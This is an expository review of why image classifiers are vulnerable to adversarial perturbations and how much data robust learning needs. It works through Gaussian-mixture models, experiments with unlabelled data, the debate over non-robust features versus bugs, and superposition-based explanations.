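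The table uses d = 100 million, σ = 50 and a budget of 0.5, with each θ_i following a standard bell curve.

| Examples averaged | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.997% | about 0% |
| 100 | about 100% | about 0% |
| 450 | about 100% | 5% |
| 500 | about 100% | 97% |
| 550 | about 100% | about 100% |

Between 1 and 450 examples, someone who checked only standard accuracy would see nothing left to improve.

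Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples give at least 99% robust accuracy, with high probability, for budgets ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one example is enough. Their main theorems leave the constants unspecified, so they show how the number of examples grows but not how many a particular dataset needs. For a fixed ε, if d rises a hundredfold, the number of examples rises tenfold. An explicit version in the appendix has a constant of 64 for σ up to d^(1/4)/32. At d = 100 million and ε = ¼, that comes to 40,000 examples, although the direct calculation shows that one is enough at such a low noise level.

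### Why no learner can manage with many fewer

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner can be robust with fewer examples than averaging needs, up to a logarithmic factor, even if it is nonlinear and has unlimited computing power. If σ is a constant times d^(1/4) and n is at most a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is close to the error of random guessing when d is large.

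The proof lets each θ_i follow a standard bell curve and asks what the training data reveal about it. Multiply each training input by its label, and let z̄ be the average of the results. By Bayes's rule, the posterior distribution of θ, meaning its distribution given the data, is a bell curve in every coordinate with centre

m = n/(n + σ²) · z̄

and variance σ²/(n + σ²).

Given the training data, a new input with label y follows a bell curve centred at ym, with the same spread for both labels. The two classes differ only in the sign of m, so the learner has no other way to tell them apart. If the attacker subtracts ym from the input, both classes have the same distribution, centred at zero, and any classifier is wrong half the time.

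The attacker can make this shift only if no coordinate of m exceeds ε. Over repeated draws of θ and the data, each coordinate has mean zero and variance n/(n + σ²), which is small when n is much less than σ². The largest of d such values is about √(2 log d) standard deviations from zero, so the attacker can usually make the shift when n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). Schmidt and colleagues use 8 in place of 2 to make this nearly certain. In the 100-million-feature example, 14 training examples give each coordinate a standard deviation of 0.075. All the coordinates stay within 0.5 of zero about 99.8% of the time, so no learner can average more than 50.1% robust accuracy, though one example was enough for 99.997% standard accuracy.

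The shift works against every learner because it depends only on the training data. It is also the same for every input in a class, so it transfers between classifiers unchanged. Schmidt and colleagues note that the argument even covers an adversary who can't alter individual inputs but can move the cloud centres by up to ε between training and testing.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds that a model learning from examples in its prompt also needs on the order of √d of them to classify robustly, compared with one to classify accurately without an attack.

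The bound should be applied to images with caution, for two reasons. First, it averages over all possible θ, so a learner with good prior knowledge of θ can beat it. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks already have some such knowledge built in, and that more might help robustness. Second, the bound is weak at realistic sizes. With the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, σ at half of d^(1/4) and a budget of 0.5, the minimum error it guarantees is essentially zero even after a single example.

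### Shrinking the training set on real images

Schmidt and colleagues therefore tested the prediction. They trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. Each subset had balanced classes and contained all the smaller subsets. For every subset size and test budget, they reported the best accuracy across several training budgets and network sizes, because they wanted to measure the dataset rather than one model.

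On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same level of standard accuracy. SVHN gives the clearest evidence because it is large enough for the curves to flatten, and standard accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did. The experiments fit the theory, but they don't show that noisy votes cause the gap, because resisting attacks is a harder task and harder tasks often need more data for other reasons.

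In a full-size run on CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a network that resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of the test images. That was still the best published robust accuracy in 2018. The network's standard test accuracy was about 87%, so the drop on new images was mostly a loss of robustness. On MNIST, the corresponding network reached around 90% robust test accuracy, only slightly below its robust accuracy on the training images.

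The CIFAR-10 result rules out the explanation that the network was too small or the optimiser too weak to fit the attacked data. It did not show whether more images would help, but within a year several groups had shown that they do, even when the extra images are unlabelled.

### Unlabelled examples

Labels are expensive and raw images are cheap. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that in the two-cloud model nearly all the extra examples can be unlabelled. Their method, self-training, has three steps:

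1. Average the few labelled examples to get a first classifier.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs.
3. Average the unlabelled inputs with their guessed labels to get the final weights.

This works because the unlabelled inputs are unaltered, and the first classifier is accurate on unaltered inputs. In the 100-million-feature example, a classifier trained on one labelled input labels 99.997% of unaltered inputs correctly, so 550 unlabelled inputs are practically as good as 550 labelled ones.

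Even poor guesses at the labels are useful. If a fraction a of the guesses is right, the average keeps 2a − 1 times the signal, so it keeps a third of the signal when two thirds of the guesses are right. Averaging over more inputs reduces the noise. Carmon and colleagues scaled the model so that n_0 labels are enough for modest standard accuracy. They proved that those n_0 labels plus 288·ε²√(d·n_0) unlabelled inputs bring the robust error down to 0.1%. When every input is labelled, their bound is 4·ε²√(d·n_0), so self-training needs a constant factor more inputs but far fewer labels.

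Irrelevant inputs make this less efficient. If only half the unlabelled inputs come from the two clouds and the rest are noise, the method needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proved that the number of unlabelled examples needed for robust learning matches the number of labelled examples needed, up to constant factors. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion for the same model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) showed that the gap between standard and robust learning also holds for a wider family of Gaussian models.

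For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues picked 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They used an ordinary network to guess the labels of these images, then trained a second network on the original and extra images together, applying attacks during training. For SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 of the dataset's own images.

| Data | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
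|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | With 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| SVHN, ε = 4/255 | 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| SVHN, ε = 4/255 | With 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| SVHN, ε = 4/255 | With the same images labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The last two rows support the theory best, since restoring the true labels added only 0.4 points. But more data did not help robustness without attacks in training, as ordinary self-training on the enlarged CIFAR-10 set reached 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

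The gains on CIFAR-10 also shrank quickly, with the first 100,000 unlabelled images providing about half of the improvement. Carmon and colleagues warn that this trend is hard to judge because the training was difficult to tune. Their unlabelled images also matched the test set unusually well, and most tasks have no comparable source of data.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-cloud model to argue for consistency training, which rewards a network for treating different versions of an image alike. It proves that about √d unlabelled points fill the gap between standard and robust learning. The theorem assumes these points are fresh draws from the clouds, but in practice such methods usually make them by cropping or otherwise altering the training images. An altered copy shares much of the original's noise, so averaging it in removes less noise than a new example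 would.

### The best robust rule for known clouds

Averaging solves the problem in the low-noise setting of Schmidt and colleagues, but it doesn't generally converge to the best robust rule, even with unlimited data. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived that rule exactly in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and matched and extended the earlier bound on the number of examples needed.

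Call the cloud centres μ and −μ, and let the noise have standard deviation 1. An ℓ∞ attacker can pull the two clouds toward each other by moving each coordinate of the centres up to ε closer to zero. No classifier can beat the ordinary optimum for the pulled-in clouds, which is linear with weights

w_i = sign(μ_i) · max(0, |μ_i| − ε).

This rule does at least as well against every other attack within the budget. Its worst-case mean margin is w·μ − ε‖w‖₁, the sum of |w_i|(|μ_i| − ε), which equals ‖w‖₂². The margin's standard deviation is ‖w‖₂, so the robust accuracy is Φ(‖w‖₂). This is also the best accuracy any classifier can reach on the pulled-in clouds, so the rule and the attack that pulls the clouds in are both optimal.

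The formula gives zero weight to any feature whose mean is within the attack budget ε and shrinks the remaining weights by ε. Robust training on the distribution with one reliable feature also discarded the weak features.

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) illustrates how much the effect of an attack depends on which features carry the signal. In one example, the attack budget is 6/√d and there are two pairs of clouds. The first pair has mean 6/√d in every feature, and the second has mean 6 in one feature and zero elsewhere. Without an attack, the best rule for either pair errs on about one in a billion inputs. The attack makes the first pair indistinguishable but hardly affects the second when d is large.

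They also tested averaging in 50 dimensions with a budget of 0.1. In one setting, the first feature has mean 1.1 and the other 49 have mean 0.1. Averaging still gives weight to those 49 features, which contribute nothing under attack. With unlimited data, its robust error settles at 19.9%, compared with 15.9% for the optimal rule. To fix this, Dan and colleagues estimate the centre and the noise from the data and apply the optimal formula to the estimates. They proved that the excess error shrinks in proportion to d/n, and that no learner can do substantially better.

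This is essentially the rate for ordinary learning on the pulled-in clouds, so how much harder robust learning is depends on how much the attack narrows the separation. If the centres are 3 from the origin and an ℓ2 attacker has a budget of 1, the attack multiplies the excess error by roughly e^(½(9 − 4)), or 12. This factor can stay close to 1 if the budget is very small, or grow exponentially with d if it is very large.

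All of this assumes equally common classes. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that with unequal classes no single rule minimises both standard and robust error. For example, suppose there is one feature, the clouds are centred at +1 and −1 with standard deviation 1, and 90% of inputs are positive. The most accurate rule predicts +1 when the feature is above −1.10. An attack budget of 0.5 effectively moves the centres to ±0.5. This makes the feature less informative, so the class frequencies should count for more, and the best robust cut-off drops to −2.20. The first rule has 7.0% standard error and 12.2% robust error, and the second has 8.9% and 9.9%.

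Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the lowest possible robust error on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images by finding pairs of images from different classes that an attacker could make identical. The gap between trained networks' error and this limit widened as the attacker's budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. They calculated the limit as if a finite set of images were the whole distribution, so part of the gap may be due to the difficulty of generalising to new images.

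### When more data hurts

Robust training can also lose accuracy on unaltered inputs as its training set grows. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied this for Gaussian clouds with a linear loss, the negative of the margin, and with no weight allowed to exceed W in size. For features with mean μ, they reported three regimes:

- under a weak attack, more data always lowers the loss on unaltered inputs
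- with ε slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and then falls again
- with ε at or above μ, the loss eventually rises and keeps rising

The proof relies on a formula for the trained weights that is wrong when a feature's sample average u is within the attack budget ε. A weight w on the feature contributes wu − ε|w| to the average margin under attack. If u = 0.5 and ε = 1, a weight of 1 contributes −0.5, a weight of −1 contributes −1.5, and a weight of zero contributes nothing. Zero is therefore the best weight, but the formula gives −W, the worst allowed value.

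With the correct weights, the average weight on a feature after n examples is

W · [Φ((μ − ε)√n/σ) + Φ((μ + ε)√n/σ) − 1].

If ε is below μ, both Φ terms grow with n, so more data always helps and the middle regime disappears for this loss. The last regime remains when ε is above μ. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, for example, the average weight is 0.32W after 2 examples, 0.16W after 16 and 0.02W after 64. A small sample often overstates a feature's mean, so the learner keeps a feature it should drop. More data corrects this mistake, which improves robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

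Min and colleagues took the formula from an earlier paper, where they concluded that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models on unaltered inputs. This also holds with the correct weights. The gap widens at first, then closes if ε is below μ and stays open if ε is above μ.

The simulations with other losses don't depend on the formula. For a single feature with μ = σ = 1 and a classifier chosen to minimise mistakes under attack, test error rose and then fell for attack budgets between 0.7 and 1, and kept rising for larger ones. So the middle regime may exist in other settings.

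The second theoretical example is less persuasive. It places pairs of points with opposite labels at heights μ and −μ, and the classifier draws a boundary between them. With no data, the boundary defaults to height zero, which classifies every point correctly. If ε exceeds 2μ, protecting one training point pushes the boundary past its partner, so each new location in the sample adds a mistake. More data hurts here largely because the default boundary was already correct.

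### Without the Gaussian assumption

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) replaces the two clouds with much weaker assumptions. The inputs fill a d-dimensional cube fairly evenly, the probability of each label varies smoothly across the cube, and few inputs have nearly even odds between the labels. An attacker can move each input by up to r in ℓ2 norm.

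They found that the smallest achievable excess of robust error over the lowest possible standard error is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the training set grows, and the second depends on r and the smoothness but not on the number of examples. In a simple case, the label probability changes at a limited rate, and the share of inputs whose label probability is within a given distance of one half is proportional to that distance. With n examples and d features, the terms are then of the order of n^(−2/(d+2)) and r. With 10 features, halving the first term takes 64 times as many examples and leaves the second unchanged.

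The learner needs many more examples here than for two Gaussian clouds, even without an attack, because it has to map the boundary in detail instead of estimating one direction. The second term comes from inputs within r of the boundary, which remain vulnerable even when the learner knows the distribution exactly. Smoothing the boundary reduces the number of these inputs but can put the boundary in the wrong place. As a result, for some attack sizes, any learner that achieves the best rate for standard error has a worse rate under attack than another learner could achieve.

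## Stretched Gaussians, and weak features in real images

The two clouds in the sample-size model are round, with equal noise in every direction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used stretched clouds, which vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, to explain what an ℓ2 attack exploits. They also tested whether photographs contain predictive features that a small attack can reverse, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results.

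### Two features with unequal spread

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a Gaussian distribution centred at yμ with covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The most accurate rule for predicting y is sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ). If the features are independent, this rule weights each feature by its entry in μ divided by its variance.

Dividing by the variance gives more weight to features that barely vary. Suppose feature 1 has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while feature 2 has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. Feature 2 is the better predictor, because its mean is three standard deviations from zero instead of two. Used alone, feature 2 is right 99.87% of the time and feature 1 is right 97.7% of the time. The weights are 2/1 = 2 for feature 1 and 0.3/0.01 = 30 for feature 2, and the combined rule is right 99.98% of the time.

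But the class centres are only 0.6 apart along feature 2, compared with 4 along feature 1. An ℓ2 attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, which is about 30ε here, and the mean margin is 13. The rule is therefore right about half the time at a budget of 0.43 and 28.6% of the time at 0.5. A rule using only feature 1 would still be right 93.3% of the time at a budget of 0.5.

On a plot with feature 1 on the horizontal axis, the line joining the class centres and the most accurate boundary are both nearly horizontal, so the boundary runs almost along that line. Each class centre is 2.02 from the origin but only 0.43 from the boundary.

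Feature 2 predicts the label well on its own, so it is not a weak feature. But it resembles the average of the 10,000 weak features in the running example, because both have a small mean and an even smaller standard deviation.

### How robust training turns the boundary

The learner that Ilyas and colleagues analysed fits a bell curve to each class and gives each input the label whose curve makes it more likely. In the robust version, an attacker first moves every training input to make it as unlikely as possible under the fitted curve. Their Theorem 2 shows that the robust fit keeps the true mean but replaces Σ with

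Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the attack budget grows.

This has a simpler form when the features are independent. Robust training raises each standard deviation from σ_i to σ_i + u_i, where u_i(σ_i + u_i) is the same for every feature and the squares of the u_i add up to ε². Features with smaller standard deviations therefore get larger increases. With ε = 0.5, the learned standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.21 for feature 1 and from 0.1 to 0.55 for feature 2. The weights become 1.37 and 0.98.

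| Budget in training | Weight on feature 2 per unit on feature 1 | Angle between the weights and the line joining the centres | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 78° | 99.98% | 28.6% |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 67° | 99.85% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 27° | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Very large | 0.15 | 0° | 98.0% | 93.8% |

The boundary is perpendicular to the weights, so it turns with them until it crosses the line joining the classes at a right angle. Training against a budget of 0.5 lowers standard accuracy by 1.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 66 points.

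This differs from ordinary adversarial training because the attacker pushes inputs away from their own class centre, not toward the boundary. The theorem also covers a relaxed problem, which limits the average squared length of the changes instead of the length of each one. Ilyas and colleagues state it only for small budgets. But the same equations still have a solution at a budget of 0.5, and in this example the resulting rule is almost exactly the best linear rule against a true ℓ2 attack of that size.

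Their Theorem 1 concerns how much stretching adds to the damage. It lets the attacker move inputs any distance, at a cost of C times the squared length of the move. (The printed statement omits the square, but the proof uses it.) The attack then raises the ordinary learner's loss in proportion to

Σ_i (1 + 1/(Cσ_i² − 1))² − d.

For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the cloud is round. With C = 200, it is 3.01 for the two features above and 0.04 for a round cloud with the same total variance. Ilyas and colleagues describe the vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The classifier's distance is in standard deviations of the data, while the attacker's budget is in Euclidean length.

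Theorem 3 compares the direction of the weights with the line joining the class centres, for the least favourable choice of μ. In the example, the largest possible angle between them falls from 79° to 41° after robust training with a budget of 0.5. This could explain why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people, as Tsipras and colleagues observed. But the theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee a smaller angle for every μ.

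### A training set without the fragile features

To apply these ideas to photographs, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst allowed change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful.

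Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so they used trained networks to separate the two kinds. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and treated its last hidden layer as the set of robust features. For each training image, say of a dog, they picked another training image at random and altered it step by step until the last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to the dog. They labelled the result "dog". Features the network ignores should stay as they were in the random image, where they are unrelated to the label.

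They then trained a new network normally, without attacks, on these altered images and tested it on normal images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Standard accuracy | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
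| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2%, which is strong evidence that the data contribute to the fragility. But the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one. A network trained on a version of the robust dataset correctly classified 62.5% of attacked test images when they had been altered in the same way as its training images, so some of this gap comes from the difference between altered and normal images.

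Later tests with ℓ∞ attacks found less robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and measured 42.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 4/255. In one test, a network trained on a robust dataset had 12.4% robust accuracy.

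### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tests whether a network can learn from fragile features alone. They attacked each CIFAR-10 training image so that a normally trained network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match, so the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. For example, they might imperceptibly alter a photograph of a cat until the network classified it as a deer, then add it to the new set as a deer.

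The new labels come in two versions. In the random version, each image gets a random label, so its visible content doesn't predict the label. In the shifted version, every class gets the label of the next class in the list, so all the cats are labeled as deer. A network that learns from the visible content of the shifted set will label normal cats as deer. Only a network that learns from the small perturbations can label normal images correctly.

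| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The figures are accuracies on normal test images, scored against their true labels. Restricted ImageNet groups photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds, so guessing would score about 10% on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on shifted labels gave normal images their true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2%.

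The toy distribution with one reliable feature, x_1, and 10,000 weak features predicts this result. If we attack every input with a budget of 0.06 and reverse its label, the weak features match the new labels exactly as well as they matched the old ones, but x_1 disagrees with the new label 95% of the time. The most accurate rule for this new dataset therefore counts x_1 as evidence for the opposite label. That rule is still right 99.4% of the time on the original data, because the weak features nearly always outvote x_1.

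Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the shifted-label experiment using attacks on an adversarially trained network. With the same budget, these attacks rarely changed that network's prediction, so they should add few predictive features. A network trained on the resulting images gave normal images the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the true label 5.8% of the time. So a network does not learn the true classes from mislabelled images alone, and the result depends on the type of perturbation.

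The random-label version has a weakness, which is that the perturbations may contain faint traces of robust features that match the new labels too. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces can account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of 88%. The shifted version is less open to this objection because its visible features point to the wrong answer.

The experiment also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the shifted set made with a ResNet-50. Some types then scored higher than others on normal images, and attacks on the ResNet-50 more often fooled those same types after ordinary training. One would expect this if networks pick up the same fragile features, as in the toy model.

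### Attacks that carry no useful feature

A new network learns nothing about the true classes from some adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such examples by attacking one CIFAR-10 network while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting points, on the correct answer. Each step of the attack lowers the sum of the target network's loss on the chosen wrong label and the ten networks' average loss on the true label.

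The comparison below uses ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. The ordinary attack is projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient of the loss.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | After training on shifted labels: true label | After training on shifted labels: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

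Nakkiran's attack works on the target almost every time but hardly ever on another network. When a new network trains on the altered images, it learns the shifted labels and almost nothing about the true classes. Even the ordinary attack gave a weaker result here than in the original experiment, because the new network chose the shifted label more often than the true one. With ℓ2 attacks, it chose the true label more often, at 33.2% compared with 27.3% for the shifted one.

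Nakkiran also built a toy distribution in which fragility comes from overfitting. Each image is all black or all white, with a little random noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A linear rule can tell black from white under any ℓ∞ attack of size up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fits 99.9% of the labels is so fragile that a change of 0.01 reverses almost every test answer. The network is still robust after one pass through the data, and becomes fragile later, when it bends its decision boundary around individual images to fit the wrong labels.

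Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing bugs in the networks won't remove the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer between networks, and that training on them doesn't help a network classify ordinary images. This further supports the link between transfer and useful features. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't settle how common adversarial examples from useful features are compared with those from bugs.

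Nakkiran also objected that every distribution has non-robust features under the definition Ilyas and colleagues use. For any robust feature, one can define a second function that agrees with it on all the data but changes wildly just off the data. This function counts as useful and non-robust even if the data have no fragile direction. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is looser than the idea behind it, and rely on the experiments to show that networks don't actually use such artificial features.

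### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues tried to sort successful attacks into those that exploit predictive features of the data and those that exploit quirks of one network, which they call adversarial bugs. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after the attack. They divided this change by the typical difference between normal images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means the attack affects only its target.

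The next table counts an attack as a bug if its score is below 0.1, the loosest of their three cut-offs.

| CIFAR-10 network | Budget | Robust accuracy | Share of successful attacks that are bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary training | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
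| Adversarial training | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs are common among the weakest attacks, but at the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on an ordinary network also move the four copies. Adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack and raises the budget at which attacks that use predictive features become the main kind.

Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time after random changes such as cropping, flipping and slight rotation. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the true label.

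Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights, mainly removes bugs. At 1/255, it cut the bugs' share of successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to manipulate predictive features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. One can therefore reduce the fragility caused by faults in the network while leaving the rest almost unchanged.

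Crawford and colleagues applied the same score to the puzzle of the robust dataset. When they attacked a network trained on that dataset with a budget of 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks were bugs, so the network was again using fragile predictive features. Their explanation is that networks build robust features partly out of fragile ones, and a dataset can't determine how a new network will combine them.

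The score may overstate the share of attacks that exploit the data. The copies have the same architecture and training method as the target, so the score would count a flaw common to all such networks as a feature of the data. Retraining partly checks this, because new networks also learn something about normal images from perturbations that transfer to the copies. In Crawford and colleagues' version of the shifted-label experiment, networks trained on ordinary attacks reached 33.4% accuracy on normal images, while those trained on non-transferring attacks reached 7.8%.

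### Features that help only when labels are present

Li and colleagues asked whether the fragile features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They made robust and non-robust datasets with supervised networks, meaning networks trained on labelled images. They then trained other networks on these datasets by three methods that don't use labels:

- contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same image
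- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion, which removes added noise

To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal features and divided the classifier's accuracy by that of the same method with the original images. The table gives these ratios for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

| Training method | Robust dataset | Non-robust dataset |
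|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across all the methods was 0.31 for the non-robust dataset and 0.79 for the robust one. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and not real features of the images.

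That conclusion assumes that a real feature must be useful under every training method. The weak features in the toy model would probably fail this test too. The label accounts for less than a thousandth of each one's variance, so a method that learns to reconstruct the input without labels would gain almost nothing by keeping that signal, even if it helps predict the label. The results therefore don't refute the claim that fragile features predict labels in new images. They do suggest that how much a network relies on these features depends on its training method, and that transfer between networks comes partly from a shared training objective.

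### Features stored in overlapping directions

Another explanation is that the weakness comes from how a network stores its features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. The overlap usually does little harm if only a few features are active at a time. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit this overlap.

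Suppose a feature's direction overlaps those of 99 others by 0.05 each. Raising one other feature by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the first feature's reading. Raising all 99 by 0.1 adds about 0.5, although the change has a Euclidean length of only about 1. The arithmetic is the same as in an attack on a vote, but it sums overlaps inside the network instead of correlations in the data. Unlike the fragility of a vote, this fragility should disappear if the network has enough dimensions to represent its features without overlap.

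Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features are active less often, such a network stores more of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis varied how often the features were active across 30 networks and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

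Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18 image networks using sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activity into a small number of separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as expected if those networks' features overlap less. An ordinary attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But Gorton and Lewis couldn't change the amount of superposition in these networks directly, so they don't know how much of the fragility it causes.

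In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) studied a small classifier that compresses one feature per class into a narrow layer. They derived the best attack from the overlaps between feature directions and found that ordinary gradient attacks nearly match it. An independent replication in 2026 confirmed this and found that robust accuracy falls as more features share each dimension.

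| Features per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The numbers differ partly because the replication trained its networks longer and used a stronger attack. Each row also has more classes than the one above, which could make the task harder by itself, but this can't be the whole explanation, because networks are far more robust with ten classes in five dimensions than with eight classes in two dimensions.

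In both versions, attacks transferred better between separately trained networks when the input features were correlated, because the networks then arranged their features more similarly. This may also explain the relabelling experiments. If networks trained on the same photographs develop similar overlaps, an attack that exploits one network's overlaps could teach another network something about the true classes.

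*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts. It uses the same kind of 100-feature network but multiplies 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four activity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of them. Elimadi concludes that robust training reduces superposition because the network gives up non-robust features and so has fewer to store.

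The experiment shows this only for an extreme case. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 or more, while a small feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could completely overwhelm any small feature. The model also reconstructs the features rather than using them to predict a separate label, so they are non-robust only in the sense of being small.

### Whether images force a trade-off

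If photographs contain predictive features that an attacker can reverse, a robust network can't rely on them, which could lower its accuracy. The 2018 results on CIFAR-10 suggested a large drop. The table compares those results with Crawford and colleagues' results for ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Year and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, ordinary | 92.2% | 0% |
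| 2018, adversarial | 79.6% | 41.9% |
| 2026, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.7% |
| 2026, adversarial | 87.8% | 61.6% |

The loss of standard accuracy has halved, from 12.6 points to 6.3. The robust figures are harder to compare because the attacks differ. The 2026 attack targets one chosen wrong label for each image, and an attack that could target any wrong label could cause more errors. On the other hand, the 2026 network is an ordinary ResNet-50 that was not meant to set a record.

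Fragile features don't have to cause a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust boundary exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate boundary that uses a fragile feature. Robust training removes the fragility without reducing accuracy. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, only the fragile features can correct the reliable feature's errors.

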